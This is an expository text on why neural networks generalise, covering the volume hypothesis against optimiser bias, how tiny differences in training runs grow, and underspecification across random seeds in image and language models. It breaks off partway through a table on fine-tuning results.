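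In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided the approximation by training without gradients. Their method, guess and check, draws every parameter at random, tests the network on the training images, and repeats until the network classifies them all correctly. They used LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. LeNet can fit these images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, but the networks found by guessing generalised well. Among networks with similar training loss, those found by guess and check were about as accurate as those trained with SGD.

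Guess and check is practical only on tiny training sets. If each answer were a random guess, fitting 16 images from two classes would take about 65,000 tries, and fitting 600 images from ten classes would take about 10^600. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches. The networks these found also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues noted that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Earlier, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained one image network with 11 gradient methods and two other methods. All 13 produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model, so generalisation evidently does not depend on one special optimiser.

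### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured volume around networks that had already been trained. Their local volume is the probability that random starting parameters would fall in a region around the trained network where its outputs barely change. The estimate takes five steps:

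1. Take the trained parameters as the centre, and choose how far the outputs may drift. They used an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities.
2. Pick a random direction in parameter space and search along it for the distance r at which the drift reaches the limit.
3. Repeat for many directions and average r^n, where n is the number of parameters. The volume is proportional to this average.
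4. Choose directions in which the outputs change slowly more often than the rest, and correct the average for having done so. The optimiser's running averages of squared slopes show roughly where these directions lie.
5. Weight each point by its probability under the distribution from which training draws its starting parameters. Otherwise, a direction that never affects the outputs would make the volume infinite.

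The fourth step is necessary because each direction's length is raised to the power n, the number of parameters. With only 1,000 parameters, a direction 1 per cent longer than the others contributes about 21,000 times as much to the average (1.01^1000). A few long directions therefore determine almost the entire volume, and uniform sampling will nearly always miss them. Without the correction, the estimates are millions of orders of magnitude too small.

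For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). Such a small number does not count against the volume hypothesis, which compares networks with similar training loss. Scherlis and Belrose compared two such networks, image models with 3.4 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and, as predicted, ended with the smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training and fell below it around step 30,000, at about the time the loss on ordinary held-out images diverged strongly from the loss on the poison images.

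Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The comparison also doesn't establish that volume caused the difference, since a poisoned network could have a small volume even if volume had no effect on which solution the optimiser found. They think the strongest form of the hypothesis is probably false. It holds that training samples low-loss parameters exactly in proportion to their starting probability and fit. Gradient descent approaches a minimum much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, which distorts the proportions within each low-loss region. They find it more plausible that the proportions hold between separate regions.

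### How much the optimiser contributes

The main alternative is that gradient descent itself tends towards solutions that generalise, an effect known as implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes this as a widely held view. Implicit bias certainly exists in simple models. In the earlier network y = ax₁ + bx₂, the two inputs were always equal in training, so any a and b that add up to 5 fit perfectly. If a and b both start at zero, their slopes are equal at every step, so gradient descent always ends at a = b = 2.5, the perfect fit with the smallest a² + b². A perfect fit drawn at random would be just as likely to be near a = 5, b = 0.

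Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by their choice of starting parameters. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang's starting parameters, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With the smaller, standard starting parameters, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess and check stayed about the same.

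Large starting parameters produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network gets every training image right. The slopes then almost vanish and training effectively stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the training images. From a better start, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from those images. Guess and check is unaffected because multiplying a whole layer by a constant does not change which class the network predicts. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guessing had found and that already fitted the data, and it improved almost all of them.

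These results refute the claim that SGD and guess and check perform equally well on small training sets, but they leave a large role for the network's design. Guessing between two classes gives about 50 per cent accuracy, so guess and check achieved roughly 70 per cent of SGD's improvement over chance. Peleg and Hein found that the relative influence of the optimiser and the design depends on the network's shape. Widening the network helped SGD but not guess and check, which suggests that the optimiser was responsible for the gain. Adding layers made guess and check worse and never helped SGD, so the effect of depth seems to come from the design.

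A theoretical result agrees about width but not about depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network as a product of matrices. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as more matrices are multiplied.

Experiments with more data have given the volume hypothesis more support. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of parameter space corresponds to each level of test performance. On four tasks, the low-loss networks that filled the most volume generally performed as well as or better than networks trained with SGD, although the advantage shrank in wider networks.

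Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks whose roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights could each be only +1 or −1, which turns volume into a count of settings. A program wandered through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. The amount of steering needed to even out the visits shows how many settings share each combination. Some runs took more than three weeks. The most common test accuracy among perfect fits is what random drawing would almost always give, and for the basic network it compares with gradient descent as follows:

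| Training images | MNIST, random fits | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fits | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing and, like MNIST, has ten classes. The gap fell from 30.2 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as the amount of data grows.

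The choice of measure affects how strong this conclusion looks. On MNIST, random fits achieved 38 per cent of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 images and 83 per cent with 600. But they made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by that measure gradient descent's advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the advantage shrank by both measures. In a deeper network the MNIST gap widened again between 300 and 600 images. Nobody has run a comparable test on a large language model, and 600 images is very little data by modern standards.

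Random fits and trained networks can be different kinds of solution even when they score equally well. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. Some were trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and others were found by sampling that favours high-volume solutions. After both groups had memorised some noisy new data, the high-volume networks still solved about 95 per cent of the original test problems, while the AdamW networks solved about 75 per cent. AdamW had therefore not simply picked typical high-volume solutions.

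### Whether volume is an explanation at all

Pakman and colleagues also object to the hypothesis on logical grounds, writing that volume as a basic explanation is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a solution generalises depends on the right answers for new inputs, which the training data do not determine. Once the seven-input network has learned its 64 training rows, the volume of each perfect fit is fixed, but any of those fits could be the true function, and a fit that generalises well under one choice will generalise badly under another. If the true function is left open, "good solutions fill most of the volume" has no definite meaning. If good solutions are defined as those that agree with the true function, the claim means only that random fits do well. Pakman and colleagues regard simplicity bias as the real explanation and large volume as its consequence, because the bias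 can be defined without reference to the right answers.

The best reply is to state in advance what kind of true function is assumed, and then prove that its volume is large. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, did this for networks of width W and depth D. They assumed that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could produce the correct outputs. They then considered parameters drawn evenly from all those that fit n training examples. With high probability, the chance of a wrong output on a new input is at most about

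w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof works by counting the ways to fit a small network of width w inside a large one of width W. In each layer, w units copy the small network, and their connections from the other W − w units must be close to zero so that those units don't interfere. This restricts about w × W of the layer's W × W parameters and leaves the rest free to vary. If the large network has width 1,000 and the small one has width 10, about 99 per cent of the parameters are free. A solution that needed every unit would leave the parameters much less free to vary, and so would occupy far less volume.

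The theorem avoids circularity, because its assumption about the true function does not involve volume and it could have turned out false. But much of the objection still stands, since the explanation relies on simplicity, here in the form of a small network. The theorem is also about networks drawn at random, so it proves that networks can generalise without help from the optimiser, but not that real ones do. The bound gets weaker as W grows, so it cannot explain why wider networks often do better in practice.

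### Several simple functions can fit the same data

A bias towards simple functions rules out most possible outcomes, but it does not narrow them to one. The upper bound on probability is the same for every function of the same complexity, and there can be as many as about 2^K functions of complexity K.

The two-input perceptron is a small example of this. Suppose the output in the training data is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when both are 1. Four of the functions the perceptron can compute fit these data: "copy the first input", "copy the second input", "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1". Given the probabilities worked out above, a random perceptron that fits the data has a 2/7 chance of computing each of the first three and a 1/7 chance of computing the last. Any two of these functions disagree on at least one of the two cases where the inputs differ. No measure of simplicity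 that treats the two inputs alike can rank copying the first above copying the second.

In the odd-and-even experiment, Mingard and colleagues counted about 10^30 possible sets of answers to the 100 test images. Only a few tens of these sets accounted for 90 per cent of the probability, both for SGD and for random draws. This concentration makes a low error rate very likely, but any two of these sets still differ on at least one image, and the one a given run reaches depends on the seed.

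## How small differences in a training run grow

A developer who runs the same recipe twice usually gets two different networks. The random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. It often also sets random changes to the training examples, such as flipping an image, and dropout, a technique that switches off random units at each step. Fixing the seed makes all of these the same in both runs, but the networks can still differ because parallel hardware does not always round sums the same way.

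### A sum that depends on the order of addition

Computers store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Adding a small number to a huge one can therefore lose the small one altogether. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

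The exact sum in the first bracket has 22 digits, and the usual 64-bit format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 disappears. In another test, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all very close to the correct answer of zero.

A graphics chip adds a long list of numbers by splitting the work among many cores. In some programs, each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Other programs fix the order, and their results repeat exactly on the same chip and software. According to Thinking Machines, the backward pass of attention is the only common step in language models that becomes much slower when the order is fixed. One widely used program for that step avoids the problem by doing 40 per cent more arithmetic.

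### Changing one bit of one parameter

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of variation matters. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image network 100 times on CIFAR-10, holding the other sources fixed. They then tried the smallest change a computer can make, raising or lowering one randomly chosen starting parameter by a single bit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

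| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random flips and crops | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one parameter | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The networks were about 90 per cent accurate, so two of them would disagree on about 19 per cent of images if their errors were independent. A difference of a single bit produced more than half that much disagreement. In one pair of runs, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training it had shrunk to about 0.1 points.

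All the sources have similar effects because training amplifies any difference, however small, to about the same final size. This happens only in models with at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, its test predictions stayed exactly the same. A small language model behaved like the image network. On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, the one-bit change caused only about half as much disagreement as all the sources together.

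### Randomness, chaos and computational irreducibility

A process can be hard to predict because it is random, chaotic or computationally irreducible, and it can have any one of these properties without the others.

An outcome is random if it depends on a draw the forecaster does not know. The toy network's end point is random in this sense, but the network isn't chaotic. Starting from a = 1.01 instead of 1 moves the end point by less than 0.002 in either parameter.

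In a chaotic process, tiny differences grow until they dominate the result. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole part. An error of one ten-billionth in the starting number doubles at every step and reaches about 0.4 after 32 steps, which makes the forecast useless. But someone who knows the starting number exactly can find the result after n steps directly, by multiplying that number by 2^n and dropping the whole part.

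*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines computational irreducibility for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. An automaton is computationally irreducible if the only way to know its state after n steps is to run all n steps. This can be true even if we know the starting state exactly and nothing is random.

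Neural network training is random and, at least early on, behaves chaotically. Fixing the seed and the order of every sum would deal with both, since anyone could then repeat the run exactly. But forecasting the Marin run by repeating it would take another 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Whether a forecast could use less computation depends on how much of training is irreducible.

### Wolfram's argument about machine learning

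Stephen Wolfram (2024) argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that irreducibility rules out a general mathematical science of machine learning. His evidence comes mostly from "rule arrays", small grids in which each cell computes its colour from nearby cells in the previous row, using one of two simple rules. The choice of rule at each position acts as a parameter. To train the grid, a program changes the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

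One task was to produce a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. Different training runs found different solutions, most of them complicated. A person can build a simple solution by putting the second rule at one well-chosen position, but training normally misses it. Wolfram reasons from such cases as follows:

1. Even very simple programs often behave in complex ways.
2. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone could understand it.
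3. The complex behaviour it finds is typically irreducible.
4. There is therefore no general explanation of how a trained system gets its results, beyond tracing its steps and observing that they work.

The experiments support the second step well, but the third rests largely on how complicated the pictures look. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that Wolfram's earlier book on the subject does not define irreducibility exactly, and proofs of it are rare. Even if a trained network were irreducible, anyone could find its output for a single prompt by running it, which would take about 46 billion operations per token for Marin. Irreducibility would matter much more to someone who wanted to know its outputs for every possible prompt.

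Some coarse features of a process can be predictable even when the process is irreducible, meaning that its details can be found only by simulating every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarser descriptions of the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. But three neighbouring cells can all be black only if those cells and the cell on either side were all black one step earlier. You can therefore tell whether a block of three will be all black after n steps by checking whether the 2n + 3 cells centred on it all started black.

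Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules, although some of these descriptions are as complex as the original. They knew of only one rule that had been proven irreducible, rule 110, and they found a trivial fact that can be predicted about it, that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the start. So an irreducible rule can still be partly predictable, but the predictable part may be of little interest.

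Wolfram accepts that such exceptions exist and calls them "pockets of computational reducibility". He gives the smooth training curves of large networks as an example, but doubts that these pockets will reveal much about what a network computes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They expect a theory that predicts coarse averages, as physics does for gases. They point to simple networks whose training mathematicians can already solve exactly, and to formulas that predict the loss of large networks. Both sides expect some averages to be predictable, but they disagree about whether these will include the properties people most want to know, which experiments on small grids of coloured cells cannot settle.

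### Measuring how far two trained networks have diverged

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when training is most sensitive to a small change. They removed all randomness, so that two unperturbed runs ended with identical networks. They then trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and trained both copies to the end on the same data in the same order. They compared the results in four ways:

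| Measure | What it compares | Effect of merely reordering one network's units |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance | The two lists of parameters | Increases |
| Loss barrier | The loss on a straight line between the networks | Usually increases |
| Barrier after alignment | The same, after matching up the units | None, if the matching succeeds |
| Angular CKA | The outputs of a late hidden layer on the same inputs | None |

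To find the loss barrier, one mixes the two networks' parameters in varying proportions and computes the loss of each mixture. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of parameters and L is the loss, the barrier is the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. The toy network's two end points, (1.56, 3.20) and (3.20, 1.56), both have almost no loss. Halfway between them, at (2.38, 2.38), the output is 11.3 instead of 10 and the loss is about 1.8, so the barrier is about 1.8.

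Two networks with a barrier of about zero have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say they lie in the same basin. Mode connectivity in general only requires a low-loss path, which may be curved. The two toy networks have this weaker property because the loss is zero all along the curve ab = 5.

Alignment removes barriers that come only from the order of the units. Suppose one network computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ using one hidden unit for each input, and a second is identical except that its units are swapped. Averaging their parameters gives a network that computes 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂, which is wrong. Swapping the units back before averaging removes the barrier. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier studies in which alignment brought independently trained networks into the same basin. But alignment can't remove the barrier between the two toy networks with only one hidden unit each, which differ by rescaling,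 or a real difference in what two networks compute.

### The first steps matter most

The main experiments used a 20-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Kwok and colleagues measured each change relative to the overall size of the starting parameters. Some changes imitated one extra training step, and others were in random directions.

At the start of training, changing a single weight out of roughly a million was enough to put the two networks in different basins, even though the change was smaller than the rounding noise from ordinary hardware. After about 125 steps, or 0.5 per cent of training, the same small changes produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only a change of 10 per cent of the starting size produced any barrier.

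Aligning the units did not lower the barriers. The matching method is approximate, so a better one might have lowered them, but Kwok and colleagues think this unlikely. The hidden-layer comparison supports their view. Reordering the units cannot affect that comparison, and it also showed larger differences when the changes were earlier or larger.

"Chaos" is a slightly loose term here. In a textbook chaotic system, a small gap grows exponentially. Neither the parameter distance nor the barrier grew that way during training, and both followed nearly the same course whatever the size of the initial change. Training was more stable with a wider, shallower network or a slower initial rise in the learning rate, but even with both, changes made at the start still led to barriers.

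*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) also found a short sensitive period. Copies of a network that began to receive the data in different orders after the first two or three epochs ended in the same basin. The first few epochs largely determine the basin, but networks in the same basin can give different answers, so later randomness still affects individual predictions. This is consistent with Summers and Dinneen's finding that test accuracy varied nearly as much between runs when the randomness began after 50 of 500 epochs as when it began at the start.

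### Fine-tuning a network that is already trained

Fine-tuning usually starts well past this sensitive period. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Changes of up to 1 per cent at the start of fine-tuning produced no measurable barrier. The networks' parameters still moved apart, but a thousandfold larger change barely increased the final distance between them, from 39.4 after a change of 0.001 per cent to 40.4 after one of 1 per cent.

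Language models fit this pattern less neatly. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining was the least stable. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They suggested that the models had fitted their pretraining text too closely, but did not test this. The exact pattern is uncertain because each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. But pretraining clearly does not guarantee that repeated fine-tuning runs will reach the same basin.

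### How long the starting point matters

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, asked when the starting parameters stop affecting the result. They multiplied the random starting weights of a nine-layer image network by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained it on CIFAR-10 in many different ways. In the main experiments, they used ten seeds for each combination.

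With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version got at least 99.5 per cent of the training images right, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent with the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this range almost unchanged. Adam reduced it to 4.3 points. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe used a higher learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It reduced the range to 0.0 points and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy.

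In the toy network, gradient descent with very small steps never changes b² − a². Starting from a = 1 and b = 3, this difference is 8, so training ends near a = 1.55 and b = 3.23, however long it continues. Weight decay multiplies the difference by e^(−2T), where T is the decay strength times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With weak decay and enough steps, a and b both end near √5 ≈ 2.24 from any positive start.

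Das and colleagues saw a similar effect in the image network. Test accuracy still varied by 17.4 points when T was about 0.94, but by less than 1 point when T was about 4.7. In the toy network, those values of T would leave about 15 per cent and less than 0.01 per cent of the original difference. The formula is only a guide for real networks, but it explains why the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of how much the start still matters.

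They conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from training, not from the random network it starts with. The experiments only partly support this, because they varied the size of the starting weights, and a network's design could still favour simple functions after that size stopped having an effect.

The study also averaged accuracy over seeds, which can hide lasting effects of the individual starting weights. Summers and Dinneen used a high learning rate and weight decay too, but their networks still disagreed on 10.7 per cent of test images when only the starting weights differed.

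### Different parameters and different functions

The only direct way to test whether two networks behave differently is to give them the same inputs and compare their outputs. The parameter distance and the loss barrier don't measure this directly. The two toy networks compute the same function despite the barrier between them, and networks in the same basin can classify some images differently.

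Networks with similar accuracy can still classify many of the same images differently. Summers and Dinneen trained 20 networks on ImageNet, changing only one bit of one starting parameter each time. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points, but two of the networks disagreed on 20.6 per cent of the images on average.

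## Equal test scores, different behaviour

Those ImageNet networks would look almost identical in a table of results, because a test score counts a model's errors without recording which items they fall on. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Their errors can overlap completely, partly or not at all:

| | Same errors | Independent errors | No shared errors |
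|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 810 | 800 |
| Only the first right | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Only the second right | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0% | 18% | 20% |

Two models that each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly can disagree on at most 200 of them, or 20 per cent, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. This limit also holds for questions with more than two possible answers. Ten such models could each fail on a different 100 questions, leaving no question that all ten got right.

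The scores stay close because disagreements mostly cancel. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on a share d of N questions, and chance decides which of them is right each time. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of √(d/N). With ImageNet's 50,000 test images and a d of 10 per cent, that is 0.14 percentage points. Two models that often disagree should therefore get nearly the same score on a large test.

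### A definition of underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. It calls a recipe underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that the developer kept out of training. More formally, let R(f) be the expected loss of a function f on new data from that source, and let F* be the set of functions the network can compute whose R(f) is close to the lowest possible. The recipe is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This does harm when those members behave differently on other data, because something irrelevant to the task, such as the seed, then determines how the model behaves there.

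Their simplest example has only two parameters. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. Both settings fit the early counts equally well, including any counts held back as a test. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

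1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD,

which is 30 per cent for the first setting and 4.5 per cent for the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) tried to measure the degree of underspecification. They look for the largest set of models that all have low loss on training and held-out data but disagree with one another on nearly all off-distribution inputs, and divide its volume by that of all the models under consideration. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for yes-or-no tasks, since no three models can all give different answers to the same question. Their practical method, which is more useful, trains several models at once and penalises them for relying on the same input features. The number of successful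 models then indicates how many ways there are to solve the task.

Teney and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give conflicting answers on ordinary test items. The two often occur together, but predictive multiplicity can matter even if a model never receives an unusual input. For example, if one model classifies a patient's scan as healthy and another classifies it as diseased, the patient's result depends on which model the hospital installed.

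### Overfitting, random error and mismatched data

An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training examples, so it does worse on new examples of the same kind. A held-out test exposes this. Underspecification is harder to notice because all the models pass that test.

Random error comes from the measurement rather than the model. In an extreme case, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random choices used to generate their answers. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on two mathematics tests that had only 30 and 40 questions. More questions or repeated tests would have reduced the variation.

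Separate training runs can also score differently by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions was 0.21, so most of the variation came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

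A mismatch between training and deployment data can make every run fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model had to use them to get the best possible test score, and any well-trained copy would do worse on unmarked skin. In an underspecified task, by contrast, a model that works in deployment and one that fails there fit the training data equally well. Retraining with new seeds helps to tell the two problems apart, because a failure caused by mismatch should return each time, while one caused by underspecification may disappear or change. Many real failures have both causes.

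### Early evidence from BERT and image networks

The experiments that established the problem date from 2019 and 2020 and used models that are small by today's standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting parameters of a final classifying layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions on average. But some models were right and others wrong on 28 per cent of the questions.

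McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, designed to catch models that rely on shallow rules. One such rule is that a sentence follows from another if it contains only words from it. This usually works, but it wrongly implies that if the doctor visited the lawyer, the lawyer visited the doctor. On questions of this kind, where guessing would score 50 per cent, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Even the best run did only modestly better than guessing, so all the models shared part of the failure, and the seed determined how bad it was. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the better and worse runs lie in separate basins of the loss.

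D'Amour and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure. They retrained a model with different seeds, confirmed that the standard scores were nearly equal, and then gave every copy a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to probe one particular requirement. They looked for variation that was large, that the standard score did not predict, and that chance could not explain. In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet:

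| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The pixelated test uses the same 50,000 images as the standard one. If two networks each get 19.7 per cent right, one can be right where the other is wrong on at most 39 per cent of the images, so chance alone would typically separate their scores by less than 0.3 points. The actual gap was typically about 3.4 points, so some seeds had produced networks that were better at handling pixelation. On ObjectNet the scores hardly varied, but two networks gave different answers for 50.9 per cent of the images, compared with 24.5 per cent for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase reflects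 the lower accuracy, since two networks that are both wrong about an image can still give different answers.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. A stress test then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many occupations. The correlation between a model's leanings and the share of women in those jobs in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender far more than others. A model's standard score poorly predicted how much it did so.

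### Repeating the pretraining of language models

Pretraining the same language model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. The largest public collection of this kind, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), contains 50 runs of the Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run took 143,000 steps on a 300-billion-token collection of English text. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, and the models learned at similar rates. The exceptions were two 410-million-parameter runs, in which the loss spiked and accuracy fell.

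The individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models were all still choosing the same wrong answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If the models choose each of four options equally often, c is 25 per cent, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions.

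Failed runs like the two outliers are a separate and easier problem, because a developer would notice them from their loss and discard them. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight seeds of one language model failed to converge and ended with losses of about 3.07 to 3.68, while the other five ended between 2.94 and 2.98. Underspecification concerns the differences that remain among successful runs.

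Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the PolyPythias runs to follow these differences through training. At each saved step, they compared the probabilities that different seeds assigned to the next token, using KL divergence, and found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
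|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Every token about equally likely | Steady |
| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that suit the context, in the first attempts to use it | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 to the end | Better use of context | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models were getting closer to the correct probabilities while moving further apart from one another. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they began. Predictions of rare words differed more at the end than at the start, whereas predictions of common words and grammatical words such as "the" became similar. Fehlauer and colleagues used only five seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of text. One of the two outliers was among their five models of 410 million parameters, which may have made that size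 look less consistent than it normally is.

Final loss depends much less on the seed than individual predictions do. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on several passes over the same 200 million tokens. By fitting a curve, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 as models grew. Repeating the procedure with three seeds changed the estimate by at most 0.02.

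The same experiments show that models with nearly the same loss can differ considerably in their predictions. For a single model with 300 million parameters, the fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.60. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several such models that differed only in their seeds, and estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as they added more models. Averaging identical predictions would not have lowered the loss, so the estimated improvement of 0.26 comes entirely from differences between the models.

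### Changes in scores and changes in answers after fine-tuning

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured changes in the total score and changes in individual answers separately. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of a range of language tasks. Four of the tasks, all with two possible answers, show the range of results:

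| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Two runs agree | Two runs are both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% | 93.0% |
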